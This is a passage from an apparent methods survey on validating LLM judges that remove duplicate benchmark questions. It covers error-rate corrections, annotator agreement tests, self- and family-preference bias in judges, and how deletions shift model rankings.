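The second test looks for copies of benchmark questions online. A search tool fetches web pages, and the judge decides whether the question appears on them. The best combination, Google with GPT-5, had a kappa of 0.44 and a precision of 0.86. Its F1 of 0.68 implies a recall of about 0.56. It missed copies partly because the search tool returned only some of the pages that people found with ordinary search engines.

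To get enough examples of each verdict, Balepur and colleagues sampled up to ten questions per benchmark that GPT-5 had flagged and up to ten that it hadn't. Flagged questions are therefore overrepresented, so recall on the full benchmarks is probably below 56%. One researcher labelled the whole sample, and a second labelled 50 random items for each type of flaw. They agreed on more than 80% of those, which is hard to interpret without a kappa to correct for chance agreement.

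*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to compare answers instead of questions. An image model answered each question about a picture five times, and the judge scored how far the five answers agreed in meaning. Two experts scored 100 of these sets of answers and settled their differences by discussion. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with either 7 or 72 billion parameters, matched the experts' score exactly for 66% of the sets and came within one point for 91%.

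Its weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.79. Being two points off therefore counts four times as much as being one point off. Neither the 66% nor the 0.79 applies to judging duplicates, because a yes-or-no verdict can't be nearly right but is easier to match exactly than a score with several levels. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the two experts agreed before their discussion, so it is unclear how much better a judge could have done.

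The strongest result comes from checking questions for faults, the task least like finding duplicates. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 questions of GSM8K. They report a precision of 98%. About 30 of the questions were faulty, and 28 of those had a problem with the automatic grading, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the key was "7". A judge that sees the key and some sample answers can easily spot such problems.

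The 98% precision is also arithmetically odd. If o1 had found all 30 faulty questions and wrongly flagged one other, its precision would have been 97%, and with no wrong flags it would have been 100%. Perhaps 98% is the share of all 100 questions that it classified correctly. The paper gives no recall. Truong and colleagues recommend that experts read the judge's reasons and then confirm or reject its verdict. This saves time when repairing a benchmark, but it is a weaker test of the judge because seeing its answer may sway the experts. Altinok avoided this problem by hiding the models' labels.

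### Correcting the number of duplicates

The number of flagged pairs is a poor estimate of the number of duplicates, because wrong flags push it up and misses push it down. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that was designed for imperfect screening tests. They write about judges that grade answers, but the formula applies to any yes-or-no verdict:

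$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of pairs that the judge flags, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the corrected share of duplicates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the same as recall. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of non-duplicates that the judge does not flag. Both sensitivity and specificity come from the human labels.

Suppose the judge from the table checks 10,000 new candidate pairs and flags 400. Its sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity is 935/950, or about 0.984. The corrected share of duplicates is $0.0242/0.4842 = 0.05$, or 500 pairs instead of 400.

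The correction can also lower the count. For this judge, wrong flags and misses cancel out when about 3.1% of pairs are duplicates. If duplicates are rarer than that, the judge flags more pairs than there are duplicates, and if they are more common, it flags fewer. If only 100 of the 10,000 pairs were duplicates, it would flag about 206 pairs, of which only 50 would be duplicates.

The estimate of 500 is very uncertain, because the error rates come from a limited number of labels. With 25 hits among 50 duplicates, the 95% interval for recall alone runs from 37% to 63%. Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected share that combines three sources of error:

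$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of new pairs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled non-duplicates and duplicates. With their adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval runs from about 275 to 725 duplicates. Roughly half of the variance comes from the specificity, even though annotators labelled 950 non-duplicates, because a small error in the rate of wrong flags matters a lot when nearly all pairs are non-duplicates. Labelling four times as many pairs, with 200 duplicates among them, would narrow the interval to about 370 to 635.

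In this example, it would be better to estimate the total from the human labels alone. If the 1,000 labelled pairs are a random sample of the same shortlist, the 50 duplicates among them give an estimate of 5%, or 500 per 10,000 pairs, with an interval of about 380 to 650. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone. The judge has to be accurate, and the two classes should be fairly balanced. With 5% duplicates, the judge would need to be right about 96% of the time on both duplicates and non-duplicates. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met their condition. GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

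The correction is more useful when the labels come from a different set of pairs. It remains valid if duplicates are more or less common in the new pairs than in the labelled ones, as long as the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. Those rates can easily differ, since a judge that is accurate on short Python exercises may miss more duplicates among long legal questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several tested models without justification, and the same caution applies to several benchmarks. Choosing which pairs to label by the judge's verdict also breaks the assumption of equal error rates. Unless the labels are weighted first, the sample of 40 flagged and 40 unflagged pairs would put sensitivity at 96%.

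Even a perfect correction gives only a total. It doesn't show which 15 of the 40 flags are wrong, so anyone deleting questions still has to worry about precision.

### Could the judge replace an annotator?

Neither kappa nor F1 comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one: a judge is good enough if it does about as well as a typical human annotator. The test needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

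1. Leave out one annotator, $j$.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with annotator $j$.
3. Calculate $\rho^f_j$, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$, the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
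5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, none of which was about duplicate questions. At least one model passed on most datasets, but with plain instructions none passed on MT-Bench or on the task of rating summaries.

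On a random sample of candidate pairs, the basic test is far too easy to pass. Suppose three annotators agree completely on 100 pairs and label five as duplicates, and the judge never flags anything. It does as well as each person on 95 pairs and worse on five, so $\rho^f_j$ is 0.95 and $\rho^h_j$ is 1. The difference of 0.05 is significantly smaller than the allowance, even at the strictest setting of 0.1, so the useless judge passes. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant for rare labels, which is the one to use here. Including many more duplicates in the sample would also expose such a judge.

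*AltRA-Test* (2026) is easier to run because it doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-world setups. For duplicates, agreement should be measured with a chance-corrected statistic like kappa, or rare labels will cause the same problem as before.

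### When people disagree about what counts as the same question

Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes that a third person can settle. Others arise because the definition of a duplicate is unclear. With the garden questions from the second section, one annotator may call "What is its area?" a duplicate of "What are its area and its perimeter?" because the second covers the first, while another may object that the second also asks for the perimeter. A majority vote would produce a label but leave the definition unclear. If several disagreements have the same cause, it is better to add a rule to the definition and label new pairs with it.

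Human reviewers also miss errors. An expert working with Truong and colleagues used unusual patterns in models' results to find 16 faulty GSM8K questions that an earlier human audit had overlooked. So when the judge flags a pair that both annotators called different, the pair is worth rechecking. But if people recheck only those pairs, any changes to the labels will move them towards the judge's verdicts. They should also recheck some pairs on which the judge and both annotators agreed, without knowing which pairs were disputed.

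Annotators may still genuinely disagree about some pairs. Lee and colleagues assume that someone has already resolved these disagreements, and their formula needs a single label per pair. An alternative is to report the judge's results under more than one way of resolving the disagreements. Suppose that, before settling on the 50 duplicates in the table, the two annotators had agreed on 40 and disagreed about 20 other pairs, with each annotator labeling a different ten of the 20 as duplicates. In this example, the judge flagged 22 of the 40 agreed duplicates and 8 of the 20 disputed pairs.

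| A pair is a duplicate if | Duplicates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say so | 40 | 55% | 55% |
| The final decision says so | 50 | 62.5% | 50% |
| At least one annotator says so | 60 | 75% | 50% |

The judge's precision varies by 20 points depending on the reading, although its verdicts stay the same. The two annotators have a kappa of 0.79 with each other, while the judge has a kappa of 0.53 with the final labels, so the judge is clearly worse than a person here under any reading. If the annotators' kappa had been 0.55, the judge would have looked about as good as they were, and the definition would have needed work before the disagreement could be attributed to the judge.

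Someone must also decide whether the benchmark keeps both items in a disputed pair. Keeping both is the safer default, for the same reason that Altinok's annotators label doubtful pairs as different. To check whether the choice matters, one can rank the models with the disputed duplicates deleted and again with them kept. If the order is the same, the annotators can leave the disagreement unresolved.

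## When the judge and a tested model come from the same family

Human labels can show how often a judge is wrong about duplicates, but that error rate doesn't show whether the mistakes help some tested models more than others. This is a concern when, for example, a GPT model decides which questions stay in a benchmark that compares GPT models with Claude and Gemini models. GPT, Claude and Gemini are each a model family, a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, training data or training methods.

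Almost all the research on this problem is about judges that grade answers. These judges can rate their own answers higher than the quality warrants (self-preference), and can do the same for answers from other models in their family (family preference). No published study of duplicate removal appears to have compared different combinations of judge family and tested-model family, so it is unclear how much of the evidence on grading applies there.

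### Preference or quality?

A judge that prefers its own answers in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may really be better 70% of the time. To separate the two, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge with a panel of three other models, whose combined verdicts they call gold judgments. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

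$$\mathrm{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers win, first according to the judge and then according to the panel. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, so its verdicts are less reliable than the term "gold" implies.

One of their pairs shows why the correction matters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points. Without the correction, its 52.3% would look like slight self-preference. Llama rated the two models as equal, so it overrated its own answers by 4.5 points.

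Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 41.7 points with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points with 14 billion. The smaller model's score may have little to do with self-preference. A judge that picks at random because it can't tell good answers from bad ones gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives those answers a win rate of 8%, which is plausible for such a small model, the DBG score is 42 points without any self-preference.

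*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that experiments often misclassify a judge's uncertainty as self-preference. It reproduced four well-known self-preference experiments and added matched control groups. With these controls, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

No panel is needed when tasks have a correct answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks. The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), and much of this preference was justified. When exactly one of two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its choice was right 96.6% of the time.

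That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a strong model's answer is usually the correct one. If a model solves 80% of problems and its competitor 50%, independently of each other, a judge that always chose the model's answer would be right in 80% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its competitor right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. This may not be favouritism, since a model may make the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

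### From a judge's own answers to its relatives'

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated self-preference and family preference together. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three people also graded every answer. The statistical model predicts the score that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on criterion $d$:

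$$\tilde{S}_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf{1}[m \neq j,\ F(m) = F(j)] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

$S_{idm}$ is the average human score, used as a proxy for quality, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge's scores follow it. The constant $\alpha$ is shared by all judges, $\delta_j$ adjusts for how generous or strict each judge is, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for differences between criteria. The other terms are self-preference $\gamma_j$, family preference $\lambda_{F(j)}$ (where $F(j)$ is the judge's family) and random error $\epsilon_{idmj}$.

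GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but so was the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human scores were also noisy, with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, averaging only 0.28. If those scores don't reflect real differences in quality, the statistical model can wrongly attribute the differences to preference. However, the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of models from other families.

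A similar analysis in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that newer Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

Another approach is to hold the answer constant and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare answers from the same four families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. If $P(j,c)$ is the share of comparisons that family $c$ wins according to judge $j$, the preference for family $f$ is

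$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

| Family | Wins according to its own family's judge | Wins according to the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded values. Comparing how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others would have given very different results. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% of their comparisons and the other families an average of 50.1%, so it looks neutral by that measure. But the other judges gave Yi answers only 42.1%, which means the Yi judge was rating weak answers as highly as better ones.

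The judges changed their verdicts 55.4% of the time when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as half a win for each side, which cancels the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them. They also found that answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per token, as other answers. Including this predictability in the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that judges favour familiar text.

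According to the paper, no judge graded its own answers. This seems unlikely to be true of both runs, because the larger model of each family judged the answers in the main experiment and the smaller one judged the same answers in a repeat run. If the answers came from these models, one of the runs included self-grading. The overall effect was nearly the same in both runs, at 6.7 and 6.6 points.

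The most recent models also show the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven.

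On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Naming the model that wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so the judges were probably not reacting to a recognised name. The effect was less consistent in the scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, probably because it grades all answers strictly and other models' answers even more strictly than its own.

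Judges from the same family placed their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues write that they can't separate self-preference from family preference here, because the average includes judges ranking their own answers. But if all judges and answers count equally, their two averages are enough for a rough estimate. Let $e$ be a judge's preference for its own answer and $s$ its preference for the answer of the other model in its family, both measured against judges from other families. One of the seven other judges is a relative of the author, so the two averages are

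$$e - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{e+s}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives $e \approx 1.39$ and $s \approx 1.16$. On these figures, judges favoured their relative's answers almost as much as their own.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 image-describing models they tested favoured their own descriptions, and that models in some families favoured each other's. Their scores are standardised separately for each model that wrote the descriptions, so they show how unusual a judge's rating is but not how many points the preference adds.

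*User as Code* (2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, does not rule out that judges favor models from their own family, even though a Gemini judge and a Claude judge ranked its seven systems identically. Gemini wrote the answers for all seven, so a Gemini judge that favored its own family would have raised all their scores and could have left their order unchanged.

Unlike these judges, a judge of duplicates usually sees two questions, perhaps with their answer keys, and none of the tested models' answers, so it has no answer to favour. Being from the same family as a tested model could still influence which questions it keeps, but only in less direct ways.

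### Questions written by the judge's family

Language models now write many benchmark questions, and models tend to do well on questions they wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then take them all. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a benchmark written by people. On average, models gained 0.103 on their own maths benchmarks and 0.058 on their own language benchmarks. If the reference group's average score is 60%, these gains are about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

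A model that writes a wrong answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets a point for it. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the gain in maths and 80% in language to this, and the rest to the choice of questions and their wording.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a similar effect in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated them into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. In a separate test with general questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude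 had almost no advantage when they both wrote and graded, but GPT-4.1 still ranked about 0.2 places higher.

This can affect duplicate removal only if the benchmark contains questions from several authors and the judge deletes different shares of each author's questions. Suppose GPT and Claude each wrote 500 of 1,000 questions, and a GPT judge deletes 10% of GPT's questions and 20% of Claude's. GPT's share rises from 50% to 52.9% (450 out of 850). If GPT models score 10 points higher on GPT's questions than on Claude's, their overall score rises by about 0.3 points. In general, the effect is the change in share multiplied by the difference in performance, so it is small unless the judge deletes the authors' questions at very different rates.

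A change in share doesn't prove that the judge is unfair, because some models repeat themselves more than others, and a fair judge might delete many of their questions. This could reduce a repetitive model's advantage on its own test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled its other texts more than they resembled texts by the other two models. When they kept the 50 of each model's 200 texts that were least like its others, the advantage was smaller than with 50 random texts: 0.17 places instead of 0.21 for Gemini, 0.20 instead of 0.24 for GPT, and slightly negative instead of 0.05 for Claude. They measured similarity by shared strings of characters, without a judge, but this is probably the closest anyone has come to testing how removing repeats affects that advantage.

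A test of whether judges treat questions from their own family differently could have models from several families write questions on the same topics, with known duplicates among them. Judges from each family would then check the same pairs, which is essential for the reason the Yi example shows. If the GPT judge misses more duplicates among GPT's questions than the other judges do, while all judges do about equally well on the rest, then sharing a family with the question writer affects a judge's verdicts.

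Answer keys need a separate check. If two paraphrases of a question have conflicting keys and a GPT model wrote the wrong key, a GPT judge may mark that key as correct and keep that version. Other GPT models that make the same mistake would then be scored as correct. An experiment could test for this by deliberately including such pairs and having people verify the keys.

### Model answers used as evidence

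Someone might show the judge several models' answers to both questions, since similar solutions could reveal a duplicate. Family preference could then return, though not necessarily in its usual form. Because the judge is deciding whether two questions are the same rather than which answer is better, a preference for an answer from its own family would matter only if it made the judge rely on that answer's interpretation of the question.

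The closest test is in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), which presents a benchmark about keeping track of business projects. In one task, models report changes to documents, and a judge decides whether each reported change matches one in the answer key. The benchmark's developers repeated the judging on 30 of these questions and 28 of another type, replacing the original GPT judge with a Claude judge. Four sets of answers came from GPT and one from a Claude agent. The ranking stayed the same, and the Claude agent's lead was larger under the GPT judge than under the Claude judge, the opposite of what family preference would produce. However, there were too few questions to rule out a small effect, and the judge compared answers with a key, whereas finding redundant questions means comparing questions with each other.

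A direct test would show the judge the same pairs of questions and change only which model's answers accompany them. The answers from different models should be equally good, and some should misread a question. If the judge accepts more misreadings from models in its own family, the answers are a source of bias. Leaving the answers out of the prompt removes that source.

### Blind spots shared with relatives

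Sometimes a judge has to solve two problems to see whether they are the same. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3. If the host instead opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to find nothing, the probability is 1/2.

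Suppose a judge overlooks this difference and flags the two puzzles as duplicates. A model from the same family that makes the same mistake answers 2/3 to both and gets the second wrong. Its score goes up if the program deletes the second puzzle and down if it deletes the first. Missed duplicates can also hurt the judge's family. When two hard problems are equivalent but look different, and the judge can't solve either, both stay in the benchmark, and related models that can't solve them lose two points instead of one.

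Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

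Coming from the same family explains only a small part of why models make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the overlap in two models' mistakes, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added 2.2. More accurate models had more mistakes in common even if they came from different families. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same family as the grading model, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

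Newer results also show that models from different families share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone produces an error in every forecast.

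A judge's blind spots will therefore often affect strong models from all families in much the same way. They distort a comparison between families only to the extent that models from the judge's family share them more than other models do. To measure this, one could collect the pairs that the judge flagged as duplicates but people labelled as different, and check whether models from the judge's family fail the deleted questions more often than equally accurate models from other families. The gap would have to be larger than on the rest of the benchmark to suggest a family effect. The same comparison is needed for duplicates that the judge missed.

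Checking the judge's verdicts with another model from the same family is unlikely to remove these mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) exposed judges to misleading cues, such as a user's stated opinion, and found that a second judge from the same family recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. The same concern applies to the second check by Spiesberger and colleagues, since both of their judges were Gemini models. Using a stronger model with different instructions may help, but it could still make the same mistakes as the first judge.

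### The choice of which question to keep

Even if every flag is correct, something still has to decide which version of a question to keep. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), a language model does this when it cuts a set of generated questions to between two and five, following an instruction to "prefer the more natural question with the precise answer". In the study by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, so a model choosing between versions may well rate its own family's wording as more natural.

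A shared family matters only if models do better on wording from their own family. Yuan and colleagues tested something close to this by having models paraphrase human-written benchmarks and then answer the paraphrased questions. The models' relative performance rose by 0.021 in maths and 0.006 in language. At an average score of 60%, that is a gain of about 1.2 percentage points in maths and 0.4 in language when the model has reworded every question. If duplicate removal affects the wording of only 5% of the questions, the gain in maths is about 0.06 points, which is negligible.

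A judge could still prefer questions that are easy for models from its own family, for reasons other than wording. To check, one could give judges from several families pairs of verified duplicates, in both orders, and ask which question to keep. Running the tested models on both questions in each pair would then show whether each judge's choices raise its own family's scores more than the other judges' choices do. Choosing at random which duplicate to keep avoids the problem.

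*SimpleQA Verified* raises the same concern about the people who select the questions. Google researchers made it by removing questions from a benchmark by OpenAI, a competitor, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the reduced version. The researchers applied the similarity filters described earlier, using embeddings from a Gemini model, and kept only one question per source page. No language model judged the pairs, but Google still chose which questions to keep in a test that its own models take.

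The published scores give little sign that removing repeats helped Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which here combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted, fell from 55.1 to 54.4 during the steps that removed similar questions. It ended at 55.6 after all the other changes, such as corrected answers and a new mix of topics. Gemini already led on the original benchmark, and its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points there to 3.3 on the final version. The paper doesn't give other models' scores after each step, so we don't know how removing repeats affected that lead.

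The rule for choosing which of the similar questions to keep may have had more influence. It favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, and later steps also favoured difficult questions. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, as expected for a model whose failures helped select the questions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by 4.0 and 4.4 points, while o4-mini rose by 2.9. Related models may share gaps in their knowledge, which would fit this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and the other changes to the benchmark could explain part of the pattern.

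### The missing experiment

All these routes could operate at once, so the most useful experiment would measure their combined effect. A GPT judge and a Claude judge would each remove duplicates from the same benchmark with the same instructions, and models from both families would run on both versions. If $s_{jc}$ is the average score of family $c$'s models on the version produced by judge $j$, with G for GPT and C for Claude, the combined family effect is

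$$(s_{GG} - s_{CG}) - (s_{GC} - s_{CC})$$

The first bracket is how much higher GPT models score with the GPT judge than with the Claude judge, and the second is the same difference for Claude models. The second is subtracted from the first because one judge may leave an easier benchmark. If GPT models score 71% with the GPT judge and 70% with the Claude judge, and Claude models also score one point higher with the GPT judge, the effect is zero. If Claude models score the same with both judges, the effect is one point. The result doesn't show which of the two judges is responsible, but adding judges from other families would help identify it.

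The procedure should also be repeated several times with each judge, since two runs with the same judge may delete different questions. A family effect would have to be larger than this variation to be detectable.

The choice of judge can affect a model's score only through questions that one judge deletes and the other keeps. Suppose each judge deletes 50 of 1,000 questions, 30 of which are the same. The two versions then share 930 questions, and each has 20 that the other lacks. If a model passes 14 of the 20 in one version and 10 of the 20 in the other, its scores differ by 0.4 points. Even if it passed all 20 in one and none in the other, the difference would be only 2.1 points. A looser definition of redundancy leaves far more room for disagreement. For instance, the pairs that GPT-4 flagged in the SubLIME-MR experiment could cover about half of MBPP.

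## What removal does to scores, and how to audit it

Suppose model A passes 20 more of a benchmark's 1,000 items than model B, a lead of 2 percentage points. A judge then deletes 100 items, of which A had passed 8 fewer than B. A passes 28 more of the remaining 900 items than B, so its lead grows to 3.1 points.

To get the general rule, let $G$ be A's lead on all items, $g$ its lead on the removed items, $G'$ its lead on the items that are left, and $f$ the share removed. The old lead is a weighted average of the other two, $G = fg + (1-f)G'$. Solving for $G'$ and subtracting $G$ gives the change in the gap:

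$$G' - G = \frac{f\,(G - g)}{1-f}$$

With $f$ = 10%, $G$ = 2 and $g$ = −8, A's lead grows by 0.1 × 10/0.9, or 1.1 points. Removal leaves the lead unchanged only if $g$ equals $G$. If the two models do equally well on the deleted items ($g$ = 0), A's lead still grows by 0.2 points.

Deleting items reverses the order of the two models only if $g$, A's lead on the deleted items, is larger than $G/f$, where $G$ is A's lead on the full benchmark and $f$ is the fraction of items deleted. If A leads by 2 points overall, deleting 10% of the items reverses the order only if A leads by more than 20 points on those items. Deleting 1% can't reverse it, because A would need to lead by more than 200 points on the deleted items, and the largest possible lead is 100.

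Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, uses the same identity in the other direction, for readers who see only the items a benchmark's developers kept. Suppose A leads B by 3 points on the kept items and the developers removed 10%. B led on the full benchmark only if A's lead was more than 3/0.1 = 30 points lower on the removed items than on the kept ones, which means B led on the removed items by more than 27 points. Readers can work this out from A's lead on the kept items and the share removed.

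The formula measures how much deletions change a lead, but a large change doesn't prove that the deletions were wrong. In the benchmark with four versions of the pen question, A led by 10 points overall and by 100 on the three repeats. The formula gives a change of −38.6 points, which turns A's lead into a deficit of 28.6, even though all three deletions were correct.

### A test on grammar questions

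No published experiment appears to have measured $g$ for items that a judge removed as duplicates. The closest evidence comes from *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026), which used language models to look for faulty labels in grammar tests rather than duplicates.

Each item in these tests is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labeled acceptable. A tested model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Some labels are bad because native speakers don't share the intended preference. Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. They counted a label as unsupported if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English and 112 French pairs. These pairs are called faulty here, although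 some may only reflect differences in dialect.

Three language models then validated every pair: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. In one version they chose the better sentence, and a choice of the wrong one flagged the pair. In the other they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. A majority vote of the three choosers made a seventh validator. For comparison, Tang and Qu formed panels of one, three and five people and scored everyone against the remaining people. These are some of the English results:

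| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Faulty pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini, choosing | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude, choosing | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT, choosing | 93.7% | 17% |
| Majority of the three | 94.9% | 11% |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% |

The models that chose between sentences agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but missed at least 80% of the faulty pairs. High agreement is a poor guide here because faulty pairs, like duplicates, are rare, so a model can miss most of them and still agree with the majority on most pairs. The recall figures are rough because there were only 19 faulty English pairs. The best validator's F1 was not statistically significantly different from that of a panel of three people.

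The effect on scores is much clearer. Tang and Qu ran ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on all the pairs. They had decided in advance that their main filter would be the validator with the highest F1 in English, which was Gemini's ratings. Among sound pairs, meaning those whose labels most people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on pairs the filter flagged than on pairs it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). The difference went the same way for all 70 combinations of tested model and validator.

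Removing everything the filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs changed it by 0.0 points. The combined figure largely reflects the French data, where the filter removed 25% of the pairs, compared with 9% in English. Calculated from the individual models' scores, the average gain is about 5.9 points in French and 2.2 in English.

Some gain would have been legitimate, since models also do badly on pairs with faulty labels. But of the 426 French pairs that the filter removed, 341 were sound. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the French test filtered this way than on a version that left out only the pairs people had rejected. In English, the models' average score was the same on both filtered versions.

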